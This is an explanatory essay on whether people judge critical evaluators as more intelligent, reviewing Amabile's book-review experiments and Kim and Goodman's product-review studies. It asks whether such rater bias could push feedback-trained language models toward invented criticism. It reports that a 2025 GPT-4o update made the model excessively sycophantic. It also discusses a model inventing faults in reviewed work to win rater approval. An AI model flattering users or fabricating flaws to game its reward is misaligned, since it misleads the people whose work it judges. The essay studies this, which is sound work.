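# The perception that critical evaluators are more intelligent, and its effect on feedback training of AI models

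## The question and the background it needs

The negative-evaluator effect is a finding in social psychology that readers judge someone who evaluates a work unfavourably to be more intelligent and competent than someone who evaluates it favourably, but like them less. The finding comes from Teresa Amabile's *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), which reports two experiments with book reviews. Researchers still dispute how widely the effect holds.

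A rater might have to say which of two reviews of a student essay is better. The essay argues that a city should make its buses free. One reviewer praises the section on ridership for comparing the city with others of similar size, and explains why that comparison supports the conclusion. The other criticizes the section on cost for counting the lost fares but not the extra drivers, and explains why the omission weakens the conclusion. Both remarks are true, the reasoning is equally good, and the reviews are the same length.

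On merit there is nothing in it, so over many such pairs the praising review ought to win about half the time. But suppose the rater takes fault-finding as the mark of a sharper mind. Then the critical review wins more than half, and the surplus has nothing to do with the essay. (There is also a perfectly good reason to prefer the critical review, which is that the student can still revise and now knows what to revise. This complicates any attempt to measure the effect in ratings, since a rater who chooses criticism because it is useful and a rater who chooses it because it sounds clever tick the same box.)

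Suppose a language model wrote both reviews, and its developer uses the rater's choice to train the next version. Enough such choices could teach the model to criticize work whether or not it has faults.

### How feedback training works

Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on curated pairs of instructions and responses, so that it answers a question it might previously have only continued. The next stage, preference alignment, introduces human judgements of finished answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

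RLHF starts with a rater who sees a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the rating scales in use. Some have five points, running from a strong preference for one output through a tie to a strong preference for the other. Others have eight points and do not allow ties. Even ratings on the finer scale are usually reduced to a win or loss before training. The resulting records are the preference data. Lambert stresses that the winning output need not be correct, only better than the alternative. The record would have the same form whether both reviews of the bus essay were sound or both were nonsense. A win or loss also omits the rater's reason for choosing.

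Training requires scores for far more outputs than people could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would have chosen. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The standard way of tying these numbers to the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

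P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an output that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters picked the critical review in 60 of every 100 otherwise equal pairs, the best-fitting rewards would place criticism about 0.4 points above praise. This gap need not reflect quality. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the reward represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator was going by.

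In the last step, the language model generates many outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons. Either method can pass the raters' habits on to the language model.

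Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for them costs around $500,000. Many developers therefore have a language model, called a model judge, do some or all of the comparing. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the judge picks which of two answers better fits a written principle. Other developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, often written by another model. A model judge learns from human writing and often from human ratings, so it may have picked up whatever people associate with harsh reviewers. Evidence about human raters can't settle whether it has, so model judges need to be studied separately.

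Some training needs no rater. When the task is a sum or a piece of code, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. No comparable check exists for whether a review of an essay is fair, so training a model to give reviews, advice and editorial feedback depends heavily on the judgement of a person or another model.

### Sycophancy and manufactured criticism

People have long worried that raters' flaws might pass into trained systems. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* starts from the hypothesis that alignment by human feedback could produce systems that exploit flaws in human ratings. Most of the attention has gone to one flaw, raters' preference for responses that agree with them.

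Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, limit the term to cases where the model endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but they note that other authors also include praise beyond the merits of the content. The wider definition is more useful for reviews of people's work, because a weak essay that gets a glowing review may contain no false belief for the model to endorse. Under either definition, agreement is not a fault in itself. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, base their definition on this point, saying that a model should affirm a valid claim and fails when it affirms one that called for correction.

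The problem has reached the public at least once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation, in which the company referred to changes meant to better incorporate user feedback. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI then reversed the update.

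The opposite failure is manufactured criticism, which a reviewer makes because criticism is rewarded or expected rather than because the work has the flaw. For example, a model might complain that the bus essay ignores the extra drivers when a footnote accounts for them. Or it might write a whole paragraph about a comma. The complaint about the comma might be correct, but only a reviewer looking for something to criticize would raise it.

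Manufactured criticism should be distinguished from harsh criticism that is correct and from a blunt tone. A review that calls an essay's argument worthless is deserved if the whole argument rests on a figure the author misread. Lambert illustrates tone with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation; one tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, and the other offers much the same advice with sympathy. Neither reply criticises any work. A model could also invent a flaw and describe it kindly, or praise an essay curtly. The hypothesis concerns valence, meaning whether an evaluation is favourable or unfavourable, and whether that valence fits the work.

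The definition depends on why a criticism appeared, and a mistaken complaint may be an honest error, so it is seldom possible to tell from a single review whether its criticism is manufactured. The evidence has to come from patterns, such as how often a model reports a given flaw in works known not to have it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the term "inappropriate pushback" for a strong challenge to a valid claim, though their main measure counts only failures to challenge. Inappropriate pushback is similar to manufactured criticism because the facts do not warrant the disagreement in either case, but pushback concerns what a user asserts, while manufactured criticism concerns what somebody has made. People who train models against sycophancy plan for this error. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trained models to disagree with users who held wrong opinions, and included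 an equal number of cases in which the user was right so that the models would not learn to disagree with everyone. Anthropic's working measure of sycophancy, which Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, includes whether the model gives "praise proportional to the merit of ideas", which, taken literally, rules out too little praise as much as too much.

### Onlookers and recipients

It matters whether the person judging an evaluator is a recipient, who produced the work under review, or an onlooker, who did not. The student who reads a verdict on her own bus essay is a recipient, and she has an afternoon's work and some pride at stake. Someone at a data company who compares two reviews of that essay is an onlooker, as were the people in Amabile's experiments, who had not written the books reviewed.

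Preference data mixes these roles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe three public datasets that differ in this way. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote between two models' answers to their own prompts, so a user who pastes in her own essay rates the answers as a recipient. The crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, were onlookers told to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries and is meant to capture differences in values. A tendency that appears in one of these datasets might be missing in another.

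The difference also bears on a proposed remedy for flattery. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the RLHF researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also be the one who rates the answers. Separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy, since the rater would no longer be the person receiving the flattery. But it would also turn recipients into onlookers. If onlookers do credit harsh evaluators with more intelligence, a developer who adopted the remedy could be trading one bias for another. (It is awkward to carry out in any case, Lambert points out, because in a long conversation somebody has to choose an answer before the next prompt can follow.)

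### What the hypothesis requires

The hypothesis is that the negative-evaluator effect, working through raters, pushes AI models toward manufactured criticism. For that to happen, all of the following have to hold:

1. Raters infer competence from negativity, even when the favourable evaluation is just as good.
2. They do so when the author of the evaluation is an AI model.
3. The competence they perceive raises the rating they give, by more than their lower liking for a negative evaluator reduces it.
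4. The reward model learns valence instead of merit.
5. Training amplifies what the reward model has learned, until the finished model finds more fault than the work warrants.

No study seems to have tested this whole chain. Some of the evidence comes from psychology laboratories and some from AI research, and each study is evidence only about the links it tested. Even a flawless experiment on book reviewers would not show how raters judge a chatbot.

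People may well judge a machine's ability by different signs than they use for a person's. Someone reading a harsh book review can imagine a reviewer who has high standards and has read better books, but it is far from clear that a rater imagines anyone like that behind a chatbot. But people do seem willing to guess at a model's intelligence from superficial cues. Lambert remarks that a user can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

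Raters report which answer is better or more helpful, usually under written instructions, rather than which seems more competent. A rater could think the critical reviewer more intelligent and still choose the kinder review. But instructions may not remove the effect of perceived competence. Lambert observes that the criteria people think to give annotators often don't cover biases such as sycophancy, and a preference for severe reviewers would be easy to overlook in the same way.

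Whether the reward model learns valence or merit depends on how the two are correlated in the data. If critical reviews in the training set are mostly the better ones, because the reviewers read more closely, then raters are right to prefer them, and a reward model that favours criticism is partly tracking quality. That preference becomes a problem when the work under review has few flaws. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a similar problem with agreement, in which a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for the right reason but still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

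Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how optimizing against a reward can amplify an existing bias, though it cannot create one. How much sycophancy arises this way is unsettled. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes RLHF as a frequent explanation for sycophancy, while Yang and colleagues dispute that explanation and point to earlier stages of training. The same doubt applies to criticism. Pre-training text presumably includes many harsh reviews, and a model could learn to criticize harshly from them before any rater had compared two outputs. So if a finished model finds imaginary faults, that alone would not show that raters taught it to.

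## Laboratory experiments in which negative evaluators seemed more intelligent

Amabile's *Brilliant but Cruel* opens with a line from a 1979 Forbes article: "Only pessimism sounds profound. Optimism sounds superficial." Ordinary reviews make it hard to test whether readers judge this way, because a hostile review and a friendly one usually differ in much more than how favorable they are. The hostile reviewer may have read the book more carefully, or may be a better writer.

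Amabile dealt with this by using two kinds of material. According to her abstract, reproduced in the weblog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, she used excerpts from real positive and negative book reviews, as well as edited versions that changed how positive or negative the review was but kept its content. A hypothetical edit would change "a patient account of village life" to "a plodding account of village life", which still describes the book as slow but now treats that as a fault.

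### The book reviews and the students

The fullest description of the procedure comes from a journalist who interviewed Amabile for a magazine article, *A Sad Fact of Life*. Amabile showed 55 students, about half of them women, excerpts from two book reviews in one issue of the New York Times. The same person had written both. She removed the name and reworded each review to get a positive and a negative version, and the students then rated the reviewer's intelligence. (The figure of 55 is the journalist's and does not appear in the abstract. The weblog The Dish (2014) carries the same passage, so it isn't a second source for the number.)

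The abstract gives the results of both experiments together. Readers rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and more expert, but less likeable. Amabile told the journalist that the students had thought the negative author smarter "by a lot", though also "less warm and more cruel". Justin Berg, who studies creativity in organizations at Stanford, also summarizes the work in his chapter for Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller's *Creativity at Work* (2020). The abstract, the article and Berg's summary all give the direction of the effect, but none includes means or statistical tests, so its size can't be compared with later findings from these sources alone.

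Negative reviewers seemed more intelligent even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as higher in quality and more forceful. This result presumably comes from the unedited excerpts, since the edited positive and negative versions had the same content. It makes it much harder to argue that negative reviewers seemed more intelligent because they wrote better reviews.

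The finding may not carry over to AI training. Readers who rated the reviewers thought the negative one was more intelligent, but independent judges who rated the reviews gave the positive one higher marks. Someone who compares two AI outputs has a job much more like that of the judges, and may well prefer the more positive output too.

Each student most likely read a favourable review of one book and an unfavourable review of another, though neither account is explicit about this. Berg writes that participants rated "the two reviewers", and the journalist reports that most students found the nastier critic more competent, which also suggests that each student compared two people. If so, some of the gap in ratings could come from a contrast effect, in which people exaggerate the difference between two things they see one after the other. Students who read both kinds of review may also have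 guessed what the experimenter was testing. For the question about AI, this design is only partly a defect, because preference data also come from people who look at two outputs side by side.

The design also affects how small a difference the experiment could detect with 55 students. If every student rated both reviewers, a standard power calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If each student rated only one, the difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect in social psychology, to have the same chance of being detected.

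The number of reviews is probably a bigger problem than the number of students. Two reviews by one writer are a tiny sample of criticism, and more students would only make the estimate for those two reviews more precise. Perhaps that writer's style happened to sound cleverer when Amabile changed the praise to criticism. The genre may also matter, because readers of a newspaper's book pages in the early 1980s were used to professional critics. Students today may not draw the same conclusion about a stranger who dislikes something online.

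No direct replication seems to have appeared in the four decades since. In 2020, Berg counted the paper among Amabile's less noticed work and called its insights understudied. In her abstract, Amabile mentions earlier research with apparently contradictory results and contrasts it with her own method. Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible?*, found the opposite effect for product reviews, mostly with participants who read a single review.

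### People who criticize to look clever

If criticism makes people look intelligent, people who want to look intelligent have a reason to criticize. Amabile and Glazebrook had already found signs of this in *A Negativity Bias in Interpersonal Evaluation* (1982). According to Berg's summary of their two experiments, evaluators became more negative when the researchers made them feel insecure about their intellectual standing, or when they expected an audience of higher status.

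Insecure people might criticize to impress others or to feel better about themselves, which requires no audience. Kim and Goodman mention both motives when they cite this research. The result about higher-status audiences is better evidence for the wish to impress others than the result about insecurity, because insecurity could make people judge more harshly without thinking about how they will look. Amabile regarded her 1983 findings as support for this self-presentational motive, since criticizing to look clever makes more sense if it does impress onlookers.

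Gibson and Oberlander (2008) tested the strategy more directly, in a study of what they called hypercriticism. They had 117 students, about two-thirds of them women, watch a short film and write a review that they would then show to a partner. They told some students to try to make the partner feel warmly toward them, and others to try to appear smart. Those trying to appear smart wrote significantly more negative reviews. These details come from *A Sad Fact of Life*, whose author also spoke to Bryan Gibson, a psychologist at Central Michigan University.

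This is decent evidence that people associate criticism with intelligence, since nobody told the students that a negative review would help. But the article compares students who wanted to seem smart with students who wanted to seem warm. The gap could come entirely from the second group, who might have praised a film they thought mediocre to be agreeable. Testing this would require reviews from students who were not told how to appear. The study also concerns the people who criticize, and contains no evidence that their partners were impressed. Gibson told the journalist that other researchers had not cited the study or followed it up much.

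The British Psychological Society describes five related experiments that he and Elizabeth Poposki ran with hundreds of undergraduates. Participants watched a short film and discussed it over a webcam, in two exchanges lasting 15 and 8 seconds, with another student who was secretly working for the researchers. Half the participants were trying to make a particular impression, such as appearing smart, confident or happy. Afterwards they tended to rate the other student lower on the trait they had tried to display, and this tendency wasn't specific to intelligence. A person who is trying to look smart may therefore sincerely see less intelligence in other people, so some of the harshness that looks strategic might reflect a skewed perception instead.

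Berg combines the two Amabile papers into what he calls the "cruelty incentive", the idea that insecure people can gain intellectual status by tearing down others' ideas, regardless of their quality, with much less work than coming up with good ideas of their own. He expects this incentive to harm organizations, because people need support before they will take creative risks, and a manager who rejects rough early ideas may never see what they could have become.

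Berg's own evidence for this comes from the circus industry, where professionals predicted how well new acts would do with audiences. He checked the predictions against the reactions of a large sample of audience members. Creators predicted the success of other creators' acts more accurately than managers did, and managers were statistically no better than laypeople. Managers also judged the acts more harshly and undervalued the most novel ones in particular. People who liked the acts more overall tended to be better at picking the successful ones.

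Berg's result is a counterexample to the idea that severity is a mark of good judgement. It is much weaker evidence for the cruelty incentive, and Berg claims only that it hints at one. He did not show that the managers were harsh because they wanted to look intelligent. A follow-up experiment suggested that their role was at least part of the reason. Managers spend their time evaluating ideas, whereas creators spend theirs generating them, which may keep creators more open to novelty.

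These findings don't apply directly to language models, which don't face the social pressure of a meeting with higher-status colleagues. But if people do criticize in order to look clever, some of the harsh reviews in pre-training text already contain criticism invented for that purpose.

### Why criticism might look intelligent

Amabile explained her finding by "implicational schemata", roughly people's assumptions about how someone with a given trait will behave. A reader might assume that anyone can enjoy a book, but that finding its weaknesses takes knowledge and attention. On that assumption, a negative review is much stronger evidence of the reviewer's ability than a positive one.

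Kim and Goodman describe a similar argument before testing its rival. On this argument, experts know more about a product and have higher standards, so they can distinguish qualities that a novice would miss. Kim and Goodman cite a 2016 study by Mollick and Nanda for the claim that experts tend to give lower evaluations than the general public. A reader who has noticed this could infer expertise from a low evaluation.

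Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the reasoning explicit:

P(intelligent | negative) / P(not intelligent | negative) = [P(intelligent) / P(not intelligent)] × [P(negative | intelligent) / P(negative | not intelligent)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks half of all reviewers are intelligent, that intelligent reviewers dislike 60% of the books they review, and that the others dislike 40%. A negative review should then raise his estimate of the probability that its author is intelligent from 50% to 60%, and a positive review should lower it to 40%. If he swapped the two percentages because he thought stupid people complain more, the same arithmetic would favour the reviewer who gives praise. The inference itself is therefore not irrational, but its accuracy depends on whether the reader's assumption about critics is true. Berg's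 study of circus managers suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong even among professionals.

Another explanation is that people generally give more weight to negative information, and this makes them think somewhat more highly of whoever supplies it. According to Kim and Goodman, people pay more attention to negative information, remember it better, and find it more diagnostic, meaning that it seems to reveal more about the thing being judged. In their account, a critic might expose a fault that the advertising leaves out, and readers could then take the usefulness of the remark as a sign that the reviewer is credible.

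A large literature supports the first half of this. Baumeister and colleagues (2001), in *Bad is stronger than good*, reviewed findings on emotions, relationships, feedback and many other topics, and found hardly any cases where good events had more power than bad ones. They report that diagnosticity helps explain some of the findings, but that bad events still have more power when researchers control for it. Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, propose that animals and humans have a general negativity bias, based on both innate predispositions and experience. But Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, argues that so broad a principle should be abandoned.

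The general bias, even if real, explains little of Amabile's result. It predicts that a complaint about a book will count heavily against the book. Explaining why the complaint makes the reviewer seem more intelligent requires a further assumption, most obviously that finding faults takes ability, which is Amabile's own explanation. Harshness is arguably also negative information about the reviewer. That would explain why readers like the negative reviewer less, but if anything it should also make the reviewer seem less intelligent.

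### Warmth traded against competence

The explanation with the most experimental detail behind it comes from research on how people judge each other, not from studies of reviews. Psychologists have found that people judge each other largely on warmth and competence. Someone who seems good on one usually seems good on the other, which is known as the halo effect. But sometimes a person or group that seems colder also seems more competent, which researchers call the compensation effect. If a harsh review makes its author seem cold, compensation could also make the author seem more intelligent.

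Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009), in *You want to appear competent?*, demonstrated it with two imaginary groups, Blue and Green. Seventy-nine students at the University of Colorado read 16 short descriptions of behaviour for each group, half about warmth and half about competence. For some students, one group was warm and competent and the other cold and incompetent. For the rest, one group was competent but cold and the other warm but incompetent. The students then rated both groups on a scale from −4 to 4.

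The competent group received a mean competence rating of 1.99 when it was also warm and 2.89 when it was cold, although its behaviour was equally competent in both cases. Similarly, the warm group seemed warmer when it was incompetent. The incompetent group's competence ratings and the cold group's warmth ratings barely changed. The researchers speculate that an employer choosing between two equally competent accountants might hire the colder one, but they did not test this.

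In that experiment the students rated the two groups side by side, one trait at a time, which encourages raters to balance a higher rating on one quality with a lower rating on another. Nearly all earlier demonstrations of compensation had also used comparisons. Kervyn, Bergsieker and colleagues (2016) therefore ran three experiments, reported in *An advantage of appearing mean or lazy*, in which each participant judged a single person.

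In the first experiment, 80 French-speaking students formed an impression of a man called MD from five adjectives. Half read that he was warm, good-natured, sociable and humorous, and half that he was cold, disagreeable, unsociable and irritable. All of them also read that he was industrious, which was their only information about his competence. On a nine-point scale, the students gave the warm MD 6.13 for competence and the cold MD 6.70, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations.

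The second experiment had 145 students and used "competent" in place of "industrious". The cold and competent person scored 6.94 for competence, and the warm and competent one scored 6.18. In the third, 75 students read about behaviour (such as being the first to offer a drink, or paying bills late) instead of adjectives. The cold person scored 7.36 and the warm one 6.66. Each group in these two experiments had only about 20 students, but all the results were in the same direction. Across the three experiments, the average effect was 0.62 standard deviations when the information the two people had in common was positive. This average includes both the increase in perceived competence from coldness and the increase in perceived warmth from incompetence.

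So coldness can make someone look more competent even when there is nobody to compare them with, but it is unclear whether this applies to someone who has just written a review. Kervyn and colleagues think the effect is most likely when information about competence is sparse or unclear. They cite a 1972 experiment by Zanna and Hamilton in which a person was already described with four traits that implied high competence. Adding "warm" or "cold" changed how warm the person seemed but not how competent. A short excerpt from a newspaper review might leave readers uncertain enough about the reviewer's competence for compensation to occur. A two-page critique of the bus essay, which shows the critic's reasoning, probably leaves much less uncertainty.

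The students in these experiments also learned directly that MD was disagreeable. Readers of a review have to infer it from the verdict, and they may think the verdict is unfair, which could change their judgement of the reviewer's intelligence. *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) covers four experiments, with 1,418 participants, on how judgements of morality and ability affect each other. As its title suggests, the inference was from bad character to low ability. Coldness isn't the same as immorality, but a reader might judge a reviewer who seems cold because he has high standards very differently from one who seems to enjoy being cruel.

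### Telling the explanations apart

Another possible explanation is that praise makes evaluators seem less intelligent, rather than criticism making them seem more so, because people suspect that anyone who gives praise wants something. The main hypothesis of *Poisoned Praise*, a paper on power and feedback, is that powerful people discount praise more than others do. Amabile's students were not powerful, and the New York Times reviewer had no obvious reason to flatter the authors, so this suspicion would have to be fairly automatic to explain her result.

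Another possible explanation is that readers see dissent as clever. Rice Business describes research by Minjae Kim and Daniel DellaPosta on how evaluators manage their reputations. In some contexts evaluators uphold the majority view to look legitimate, and in others they depart from it to look refined. If most reviews are positive, a negative one stands out, and readers might admire its independence more than its criticism.

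All of these explanations predict that the negative reviewer in a typical pair of reviews will seem more intelligent. They make different predictions in less typical cases, which nobody seems to have tested together.

| Explanation | A result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| High standards or close reading | The negative reviewer gets no credit for complaints that anyone could make without opening the book |
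| Negative information seems more diagnostic | The credit grows with how useful readers find the criticism for a decision they have to make |
| Compensation | A cold reviewer who praises the book gains in perceived intelligence, and a warm reviewer who criticizes it does not |
| Suspicion of praise | The negative reviewer seems no more intelligent than a neutral one, and the positive reviewer seems less so |
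| Admiration for dissent | Praise seems more intelligent when readers know that other critics hated the book |

Each explanation also implies a different problem in a trained model. If raters take criticism as a sign of close attention, a model could earn their approval by inventing specific faults, the most convincing kind of manufactured criticism. If the effect comes from compensation, a model could earn the same approval by being curt while keeping its verdicts accurate. If the effect comes entirely from suspicion of praise, training would reward the model for withholding compliments but not particularly for finding fault.

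## Experiments in which negative reviewers lost credibility

People are mostly unimpressed by harsh reviewers of products such as blenders and vacuum cleaners, although the explanations for Amabile's result all depend on harsh reviewers being impressive. Kim and Goodman ran twelve studies with about 4,800 participants, covering eleven kinds of product and service. In eleven of the studies, participants thought the negative reviewer less credible than the positive one. The remaining study found no significant difference.

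This is a working paper from June 2023. Kim and Goodman had already presented the main finding on a poster, but no journal version seems to have appeared. The paper still has some drafting errors. For example, the analysis of study 2F, which had 398 participants, repeats a test statistic from study 2D, which had 602. Such errors don't undermine a result found this often, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single number.

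### Blenders, wine and hiking trails

In study 1, 347 undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest each read one review of a blender. Half read a five-star review and half read a one-star review. Both reviews covered the same topic in the same vocabulary, roughly as Amabile's edited reviews had. The students then rated how credible, expert, unbiased, trustworthy and honest the reviewer seemed. The negative reviewer averaged 3.60 and the positive reviewer averaged 4.31, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

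The next studies tested conditions that might reduce the credibility penalty for writing a negative review. Readers might blame people who complain about a wine for having chosen it, so in study 2A some participants read that the reviewer had won the bottle at an event. The penalty was small overall (4.96 against 5.17), and it was no smaller when the reviewer hadn't chosen the wine. In study 2B, some reviewers of a hiking trail had a badge that said "Verified Park Ranger". The badge raised a reviewer's credibility by about 0.7 points, and a negative review lowered it by about as much, whether or not the reviewer had the badge. The penalty was also no smaller when the product was simple, when the reader was close to a decision, or when the reader had just seen an article about fake reviews on Amazon.

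Study 2G asked half its participants to decide whether to avoid a blender instead of whether to choose it, which should have made complaints more useful. These participants still found the negative reviewer less credible. Participants also rated the negative review slightly less useful than the positive one (4.88 against 5.20), though this difference could easily be due to chance. These results are evidence against the idea that critics gain standing because readers find negative information more useful, at least for kitchen equipment.

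Only study 2H showed no significant effect. In it, 297 undergraduates judged someone who had reviewed a weighing scale, and the negative reviewer scored 4.12 and the positive one 4.24. Kim and Goodman report the study as their "file drawer", a null result of the kind researchers often leave unpublished. They include it in their average for studies 2A to 2H, which is a penalty of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.54).

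### Expectancy violation

Kim and Goodman explain the penalty using the communication researcher Judee Burgoon's theory of expectancy violations, which holds that departing from what an audience expects changes how the audience judges the speaker. They argue that readers come to expect praise because most online reviews are favourable; on Yelp, 68% give four or five stars. When a one-star review conflicts with that expectation, the reader can either change her expectations or think less of the reviewer. She has seen plenty of reviews but knows nothing about this reviewer, so her opinion of the reviewer is easier to change.

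Two studies tested whether negative reviewers lose credibility because people simply dislike negativity or because readers expect praise. A simple dislike should produce the penalty everywhere, but if expectations cause it, it should disappear when readers don't expect praise.

In study 3A, 200 online workers read a review of a vacuum cleaner. Some of them also learned that it came from a brand they had never heard of, which had just entered the market with its first product. Nobody has a settled expectation about such a brand. In study 3B, 372 undergraduates each read four reviews, one for each of four things. A separate test had shown that people expect good ratings for AA batteries and chocolates, and bad ones for public parking lots and driver's licence offices. These were the average credibility ratings:

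| What the review was about | Negative reviewer | Positive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner, nothing said about the brand's age (3A) | 3.60 | 4.41 |
| Vacuum cleaner from a new brand (3A) | 4.22 | 4.07 |
| AA batteries and chocolates (3B) | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Parking lots and driver's licence offices (3B) | 4.21 | 4.24 |

The first and third rows show the usual penalty. In the other two rows, the gap between the reviewers is too small to distinguish from chance.

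Together, the two studies make a fairly good case that expectations matter. People in Study 3A may have suspected the new company of planting its own praise, but that would explain only the positive reviewer's lower score, not the negative reviewer's gain of 0.6 points. It also seems unlikely that many students worried about planted praise for a driver's licence office.

But the penalty only disappeared and didn't become an advantage, though a simple calculation suggests that it might. Suppose that careful reviewers reach the right verdict 90% of the time, that careless ones guess, and that half of all reviewers are careful. A reader who is 90% sure that a blender is good should then give a negative reviewer a 26% chance of being careful and a positive reviewer a 62% chance. If she has no idea whether the blender is good, both figures are 50%, which fits the result for the new brand. If she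 is 90% sure that a licence office is bad, the figures swap, and someone who complains should seem much more reliable than someone who gives praise.

The students in study 3B rated the positive and negative reviewers about equally. Perhaps they had milder opinions of parking lots than the calculation assumes. Or perhaps readers give positive reviewers a little credit for being pleasant, which cancelled out whatever the negative reviewers gained by being right. In either case, expectations can explain why a critic might avoid the penalty, but not why Amabile's critics were rated as more intelligent.

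### Competence and warmth

Study 4 came closest to measuring what Amabile had measured. In it, 420 undergraduates read either a four-star or a two-star review of a hiking trail. The negative reviewer again seemed less credible, at 3.61 against 4.47. The students also rated how likable, competent and warm the reviewer seemed, and Kim and Goodman averaged the three ratings. The negative reviewer scored 3.15 and the positive one 4.61, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations and the largest in the paper.

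The competence rating matters most here, but the score averages it with likability and warmth. Amabile's readers liked negative reviewers less but thought them more intelligent, and a combined score can't show that difference. If the students had thought both reviewers equally competent, likability and warmth would each have had to differ by about 2.2 points to produce the same average. That is possible, but the three ratings rose and fell together closely (their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.88), so the competence rating most likely fell as well.

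The students then read a second review by the same person, who gave a different trail four stars. Those who had first read a negative review found the reviewer less credible, which made them less interested in visiting the recommended trail. A critic may therefore lose influence over readers even when the later advice is positive.

*The Star Rating Nobody Wants to Leave*, from the Foster School of Business, describes experiments by Francesca Valsesia, a marketing researcher at the University of Washington, that looked at warmth and competence separately. Participants imagined an online reviewer's profile and predicted how other people would see the reviewer. They expected a negative review to make the reviewer seem less warm if it came early in the reviewer's history, but not if it came after many other reviews. They also assumed that reviewers became more competent over time, regardless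 of when the negative review appeared. On this evidence, criticism can make a reviewer seem less warm but has little effect on how competent they seem. The account gives no figures, and participants were predicting other people's judgements rather than giving their own.

Valsesia's result might also explain the null result in study 2H. Participants in that study were told how long the reviewer had been a member of the site, which none of the other eleven studies varied. This is only a guess, because Kim and Goodman don't report separate results for new and long-standing members.

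### Reconciling the two results

Kim and Goodman cite Amabile's work on why people criticize, but they don't try to explain why their readers reacted so differently from hers. The experiments differ in at least six ways, and Kim and Goodman's studies happen to test several of them.

| Difference | Amabile | Kim and Goodman | Evidence on whether it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the review | A newspaper critic | Mostly ordinary customers | An expert badge raised credibility but left the penalty unchanged |
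| What it was about | Books | Mostly household goods | The penalty was smaller for wine, chocolate and films |
| What readers expected | Probably a mixture of verdicts | Usually praise | The penalty disappeared when readers did not expect praise |
| How many reviews each person read | Probably two | Usually one | The penalty remained when people read several |
| Form of the verdict | Literary prose | Customer comments with stars | None |
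| What readers rated | Intelligence, competence and expertise | Expertise and trustworthiness | No direct test |

The expert badge is a weaker test than it seems. A park ranger knows a lot about trails, but people don't expect a ranger to find fault with them. Readers of a newspaper's book pages do expect critics to dislike some of what they review, and may distrust one who never does. The relevant difference between a critic and a customer could be what readers expect of them rather than how much they know.

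The type of product seems to matter somewhat. Study 2C, which had two parts with about 400 participants each, compared products that people buy for pleasure (wine, chocolate and films) with practical ones (scales, thermometers and vacuum cleaners). In the second part, criticism lowered a reviewer's score by 0.61 points for the practical products and by only 0.12 for the pleasure products, so it gave reviewers no advantage in either category. The paper reports the smaller drop as highly significant, but a rough calculation from its standard errors suggests that it might not be significant. Tastes differ, so readers perhaps have less reason to think that someone who criticizes a film is mistaken.

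In studies 2C and 3B, each participant read several reviews, some positive and some negative, and the penalty persisted. This makes it less likely that Amabile's result came only from letting people compare reviewers. But participants read the reviews one at a time, and each review was about a different product. None of the twelve studies showed participants two reviews of the same thing side by side, which is how a rater of AI outputs usually sees them.

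The conflict probably arises partly because the researchers asked different questions. A reader can think a critic clever but unfair, so ratings of intelligence might rise while ratings of credibility fall. But Amabile's readers also thought the negative reviewers more expert, and Kim and Goodman treated expertise as part of credibility. In studies 2C and 3A, they asked only how expert, knowledgeable and trustworthy the reviewer seemed. The difference in questions could explain the whole conflict only if trustworthiness ratings fell far enough to hide gains in the other two, but participants tended to answer all three questions in the same way.

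The remaining difference is the text of the reviews. To criticize a novel in a newspaper, a reviewer has to explain what the author was attempting and why it failed, and readers can see how well the reviewer does this. Someone who gives a blender one star may not have shown any such skill. If criticism seems intelligent because finding faults takes ability, as Amabile thought, then it should earn credit only where readers can see that ability. Kim and Goodman make two related suggestions, that constructive criticism might do less damage than other kinds and that star ratings might themselves make the penalty worse, but they tested neither.

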